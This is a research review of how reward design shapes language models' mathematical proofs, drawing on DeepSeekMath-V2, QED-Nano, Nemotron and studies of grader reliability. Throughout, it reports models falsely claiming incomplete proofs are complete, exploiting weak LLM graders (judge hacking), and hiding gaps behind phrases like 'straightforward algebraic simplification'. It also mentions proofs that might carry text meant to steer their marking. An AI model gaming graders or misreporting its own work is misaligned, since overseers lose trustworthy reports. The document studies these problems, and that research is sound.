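Hidden reasoning provides similar but cruder evidence. The clearest sign of a learned habit would be a model that identifies a gap in its reasoning and then presents the proof as complete. Schmitt and colleagues found no such case in the private reasoning they could read, which suggests that the models didn't notice the errors in those proofs. But a model's written reasoning may leave out information that influenced its output, so the absence of stated doubt doesn't prove that the model missed the error.

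### Which habits each limit can explain

| Limit | Unjustified steps | Boxes on proof problems | False completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap | Yes, if the model has to write up unfinished reasoning | No | No |
| Length penalty in training | Yes, if the missing steps don't affect the rest of the reward | No | Only slightly, since a warning also costs tokens |
| Short write-up | Yes, if the hidden reasoning contains the steps | No | In part, if the hidden proof is complete but the written one is not |
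| No proof found | Yes | No | No |
| Gap not detected | Explains why a gap remains, but not how it arose | No | Yes |

None of these limits explains the boxed answers. Boxing an answer adds tokens, so neither a cap nor a length penalty encourages it. Lack of ability might lead a model to offer an answer instead of an argument, as Flash Thinking did with its "Yes" on problem 6. But on problem 5, QwQ boxed a different answer after finding the right one.

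## Do the habits disappear when the proof itself is graded?

Models write much better proofs after training with a proof reward, but they still assert some steps without showing them. Also rewarding models for accurately assessing their own proofs seems to reduce false claims that a proof is complete, though no one has published counts. These results fit the weak claim but are less useful for testing the strong claim, because every published training run changed more than the reward.

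### How DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs

For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues first trained a model called the verifier to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems requiring proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. That model tended to write short proofs with many errors, so they had it revise its work several times. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.

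For each proof, the verifier wrote an analysis of any faults and gave a score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the experts' score, so if it gave 0.5 to a proof that the experts had scored 0, it received a reward of 0.5.

This reward has the same weakness as a final-answer reward. The score is a short answer that a program can check, and the analysis is the argument behind it. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, report invented faults, and still earn the full reward.

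Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that experts had graded, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. This looks like an instance of the weak claim in a different task, since rewarding correct scores had left some bad reasoning in place. But the meta-verifier itself measured the improvement, and the new training also used extra data.

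The generator, which writes the proofs, started as a copy of the verifier and was trained with the verifier's score as its reward. As its proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the researchers retrained the verifier on the new proofs. To label a proof, they ran many analyses of it and had the meta-verifier confirm any faults. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely.

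### A reward for admitting the flaw

When the generator had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the generator's assessment. All three range from 0 to 1. A response in the wrong format receives zero reward.

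Suppose the generator tries to prove the formula for the sum of odd numbers by checking four cases and writing that the pattern continues. The verifier scores this proof 0. If the generator also scores it 0 and identifies the gap, the generator earns a reward of 0.24. If it marks the proof as complete, it earns nothing. The table adds two other proofs and assumes that the meta-verifier gives accurate assessments full marks.

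| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal gap) | 0, gap named | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatal gap) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (small omission) | 0.5, omission named | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (small omission) | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 1 (complete) | 1 | 1 |

A complete proof gets a reward of at least 0.76 regardless of how the generator rates it, so the generator can't get a higher reward by writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws.

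The assessment term matters most on problems that the model can't solve. If all eight responses in a GRPO group fail, a final-answer reward gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With the assessment term included, if two of the eight admit a fatal gap and six claim a complete proof, the admissions get an advantage of about +1.73 and the false claims about −0.58.

The reward still allows a good deal of overconfidence. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of having a fatal gap. The model earns more on average by marking it complete than by marking it 0 or 0.5, even though two in five such claims would be false. The Brier reward described earlier would instead favour stating 60% confidence. An admission earns credit only if it identifies a real fault, so a model that suspects an error but can't find it has little reason to mention it.

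### What changed in DeepSeekMath-V2

After this training, when the generator had not fully solved a contest problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. This is the most direct evidence that training can correct false claims that a proof is complete, but Shao and colleagues give no rates from before or after the training.

The instructions may also explain some of the change. DeepSeek's prompt lets the model report faults it can't fix, and tells it that the worst possible response is to present a wrong solution as correct. The prompt for the 2025 USAMO tests did not mention partial solutions. Testing the untrained generator with DeepSeek's prompt would show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

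It is also unclear whether the overconfident generator had already trained on the verifier's scores. If it had, grading its proofs was not enough to stop the false claims. That would be unsurprising, because a plain proof reward gives a failed proof 0 whether or not the model admits the failure.

The results also don't settle whether models stop boxing answers on proof problems, because the required format has the generator put its own score in a box and the researchers don't count other boxes.

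Mathematical experts graded the contest results:

| Contest | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on one more | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates in North America. The model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90.

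These results reflect a large search as well as the training. The system wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

The evidence on repeated revision comes from DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO Shortlist, the generator revised its proofs up to seven times, guided by its own assessments. The average score rose substantially, and the proofs the generator rated highest scored well above the average. The verifier also scored DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. These scores are less reliable than the experts' grades because the generator was trained to earn high scores from that verifier.

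Shao and colleagues also note that proofs of the hardest problems often exceed the 128,000-token limit. In those cases the generator detected that its proof was invalid but had too few tokens left to repair it. So a length limit can leave a gap in a proof without causing a false claim.

### QED-Nano

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a much smaller model, with four billion parameters, to write olympiad proofs. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model whose faults they attribute to training for final answers. They first trained it to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, then applied GRPO with a proof reward, using problems from a collection of about 5,000. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, marked the proofs.

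The table shows average scores as percentages. Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof tests, and IMO-AnswerBench checks only final answers.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After imitation and proof reward | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| Same model, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

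Imitating good proofs nearly doubled the model's score on IMO-ProofBench but raised its final-answer accuracy by less than two points. This suggests that the original model could do more mathematics than its proofs showed, and that good examples can improve proofs without a change in reward. The comparison is rough because the tests use different problems and the model also learns methods from the proofs it imitates.

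The proof reward then added 11.6 points on ProofBench but only 0.5 on IMO-ProofBench, which is within the margin of error. It also added 10 points on final answers, so some of its benefit probably came from better mathematics. When the researchers used the proof reward on Qwen3-4B-Thinking without imitation training, scores on both proof tests rose noticeably.

One problem is to find all functions f from the integers to the integers that satisfy f(2x) + 2f(y) = f(f(x + y)). Qwen3-4B-Thinking derived a few identities, tried functions of the form ax + b, and found the right answer. It then wrote that it would prove there were no others, but only listed properties without deriving them. An experienced human evaluator gave the solution 1 out of 7. QED-Nano derived f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), which forces f to have the form ax + b, and got full marks.

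On a problem about polynomials, Qwen3-4B-Thinking found the right answer by extending a pattern from small examples, and got 1 mark. QED-Nano attempted a general proof, missed some cases and gave an incomplete answer, but got 4 marks. A final-answer reward would have scored Qwen3-4B-Thinking's response higher.

The evaluator thought the original model's circular arguments and unjustified simplifications were clearly related to its optimisation for final answers. That is plausible, but nobody measured these flaws in the model before it was optimised that way.

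QED-Nano still had some of the same habits. Its solution to problem 3 of the 2025 IMO included an unchecked claim that an example had the required property and an unjustified claim about one whole case. When it combined many attempts at the same problem, it cited a theorem that the evaluator could not find.

The human marks are also less impressive than the automated scores. On the five problems where the evaluator marked one attempt by each model, QED-Nano scored 12 out of 35 in total and Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 10. This sample is far too small to overturn the benchmark results, and the totals were strongly affected by one problem, which Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved while QED-Nano repeated the same equation until it ran out of room.

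### NVIDIA's olympiad models

In a training recipe published in September 2026, Moshkov and colleagues started with a much larger model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, and trained two specialists from it. They trained the first to imitate about 415,000 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, of which 57% were judgments of proofs and only 14% were first attempts at writing one. They trained the second with a proof reward on the 9,597 problems mentioned earlier. This reward followed DeepSeek's design but gave no weight to the model's assessment of its own proof, so a failed proof scored 0 whether the model admitted the failure or claimed success.

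The researchers tested each model on 30 problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 210. Each model wrote, judged and revised its own proofs for up to eight rounds. A jury of three models from other companies marked the results.

| Model | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Accepted proofs, round 8 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Trained by imitation | 70 | 147 | 165 |
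| Trained with a proof reward | 47 | 152 | 180 |

The middle columns include only proofs that the model itself had accepted. The final score also includes the model's best remaining proof for each unsolved problem. The proof reward raised the final score by 18 points, but the original model gained 111 points from revision alone.

Training with a proof reward also made the model stricter when judging proofs, but not clearly better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. Moshkov and colleagues had each model make eight judgments of each of the 300 hard proofs described earlier, and counted a proof as accepted only if all eight gave it full marks. The original model accepted 31.6% of the incorrect proofs, and the trained model accepted 12.4%. But the trained model also rejected 64.2% of the correct proofs, compared with 22.8% for the original.

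The reward depended only on the proofs the model wrote, so this result suggests that such a reward could reduce false claims of completion without also rewarding admissions of failure. However, the test measured how models judge a proof when asked, and they may still claim success too readily when they write one.

### Two meanings of "outcome reward"

Qu and colleagues call their method "outcome-reward RL", although it grades the whole proof. Critics of final-answer training often call that training by the same name. The term fits both methods because it describes only when the reward is given.

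| What the reward depends on | One reward per response | A reward for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | R1 | Singh and colleagues' step reward |
| Argument | DeepSeekMath-V2, QED-Nano, Nemotron | Xie and colleagues' step grades |

Models wrote better proofs with a single reward at the end, so having few rewards was probably not the main obstacle. More frequent rewards don't solve the problem if they still depend on the final answer, as Singh and colleagues' step reward does.

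The number of rewards may still matter, since Xie and colleagues got higher accuracy by grading each step. But what the reward depends on seems to matter more, and people who criticize "outcome rewards" in general can miss this.

### Pleasing the grader without proving more

A model that grades proofs can make mistakes, and training can exploit them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge grade-school mathematics without examples to guide them. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so gaming a grader may look no different from being wrong.

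Graders also have trouble with olympiad proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors, such as unjustified uses of a lemma, into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions with an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that well. The experts gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, so even human grades are an imperfect reward.

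Some grading errors are more basic. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tested models as graders of university-level proofs, found that they routinely gave partial credit to sound proofs of something other than what the problem asked. GPT-5.2 Pro gave one such proof 0.25 out of 1, while human experts gave it 0.

GRPO can make a small error like this much worse. If one response in a group of eight scores 0.25 and the others score 0, its advantage is about 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. An irrelevant proof that gets a little undeserved credit can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a complete proof. The risk is greatest on hard problems, where the group is less likely to include a real proof.

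A marking scheme can also reward an unproved step by design. One of QED-Nano's training problems concerds d(m), the number of divisors of m. Its scheme gives a point for stating or proving that d(m) is at most m/2 + 1, and specifies no deduction for omitting the proof. This is reasonable for a standard fact, but the model can learn from it that some unproved claims earn full credit.

Graders may rely too much on style. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) trained a Qwen model with GRPO to match human judgments of proofs. The model became better at judging proofs, but its precision on final-answer problems did not improve. The paper suggests that the model had learned to rely more on signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, than on following the mathematics. A generator trained against such a grader could learn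 to add text that looks like justification.

Qu and colleagues looked for gaming in QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear evidence of it. They compared the human evaluator's marks with those of Gemini 3 Pro, rather than those of GPT-OSS-20B, which had provided the training reward. Gemini's scores also rose during training, so QED-Nano had not simply learned to exploit GPT-OSS-20B's weaknesses. But Gemini had written the marking schemes, and the two graders could share some weaknesses.

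Gemini and the human evaluator disagreed by a large margin on only one solution, which QED-Nano had produced for problem 2 of the 2025 IMO with repeated revision. Gemini gave it full marks and the human gave it 0. The solution contained algebraic errors and skipped major calculations, at one point appealing to a "straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification". o3-mini's proofs use "trivial" in the same way. Qu and colleagues don't consider the solution deliberate gaming, since other models tried similar approaches. But if a grader accepts such a step during training, the reward will reinforce it whether or not it was deliberate.

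Another QED-Nano proof depended on a function being convex, which requires its second derivative to be non-negative. The function was not convex, but the proof presented its first derivative as the second, and the system's own checks missed the error.

Some developers now plan for more direct attacks. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the proof grader's instructions include a policy against proofs containing text meant to direct how they are marked. The policy shows that developers consider such attacks possible, but it isn't evidence that a model has attempted one.

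### Does a remedy that works reveal the cause?

A proof reward could correct habits that came from pretraining or imitation just as well as habits that came from a final-answer reward. Its success also doesn't show that the reward did all the work, because each project changed several things at once:

| Model | Other changes that could have improved its proofs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Proof problems, expert labels, earlier training as a verifier, a prompt that demands honesty, long searches |
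| QED-Nano | Proof problems, imitation of a stronger model, marking schemes from a stronger model, longer attempts |
| Nemotron with a proof reward | Proof problems, a grader based on another model's training, repeated revision in tests |

None of the three projects trained a matching copy of its model with a final-answer reward. The experiment would be feasible because many olympiad problems require both an answer and a proof. One of QED-Nano's marking schemes, for example, gives one point out of seven for the correct final answer and six for the argument. Researchers could train two copies of a model on such problems, rewarding one for the answer alone and the other for the whole solution, and have experts grade the proofs both write for new problems.

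Existing experiments come close to answering this question. Mang and colleagues' rubric experiment changed the reward and kept the problems fixed, but tested only problems with a final answer. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) varied parts of the reward for logic proofs written in ordinary language. Its results suggest that weaker models gained more from a reward for valid steps, and stronger models from a reward for avoiding irrelevant steps. This helps in designing a proof reward, but doesn't show how a final-answer reward affects proofs.

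Results from QED-Nano provide some support for the idea that final-answer rewards favour shortcuts. When Qu and colleagues ran the model on final-answer problems with DeepSeek's revision method, whose prompts ask for rigorous proofs, its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. They explain that strong answers often come from skipping details or making reasonable assumptions, and that the method replaced these with answers that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. Asking for rigour does not always lower accuracy, since the same method raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 61.5% to 69.8%.

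Another of their experiments counts against a broad version of the strong claim. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3-4B on the same proofs: the base model, an instruction-following version, and the reasoning version that became QED-Nano. At the best settings tested, the models' average ProofBench scores were 0.29, 2.11 and 2.85 out of 7, respectively. If training for final answers had made the reasoning version worse at writing proofs, the base model should have had an advantage, but it could barely write an acceptable proof. However, the three versions differ in much more than their rewards, and a model can write better proofs overall while still claiming too often that they are complete.
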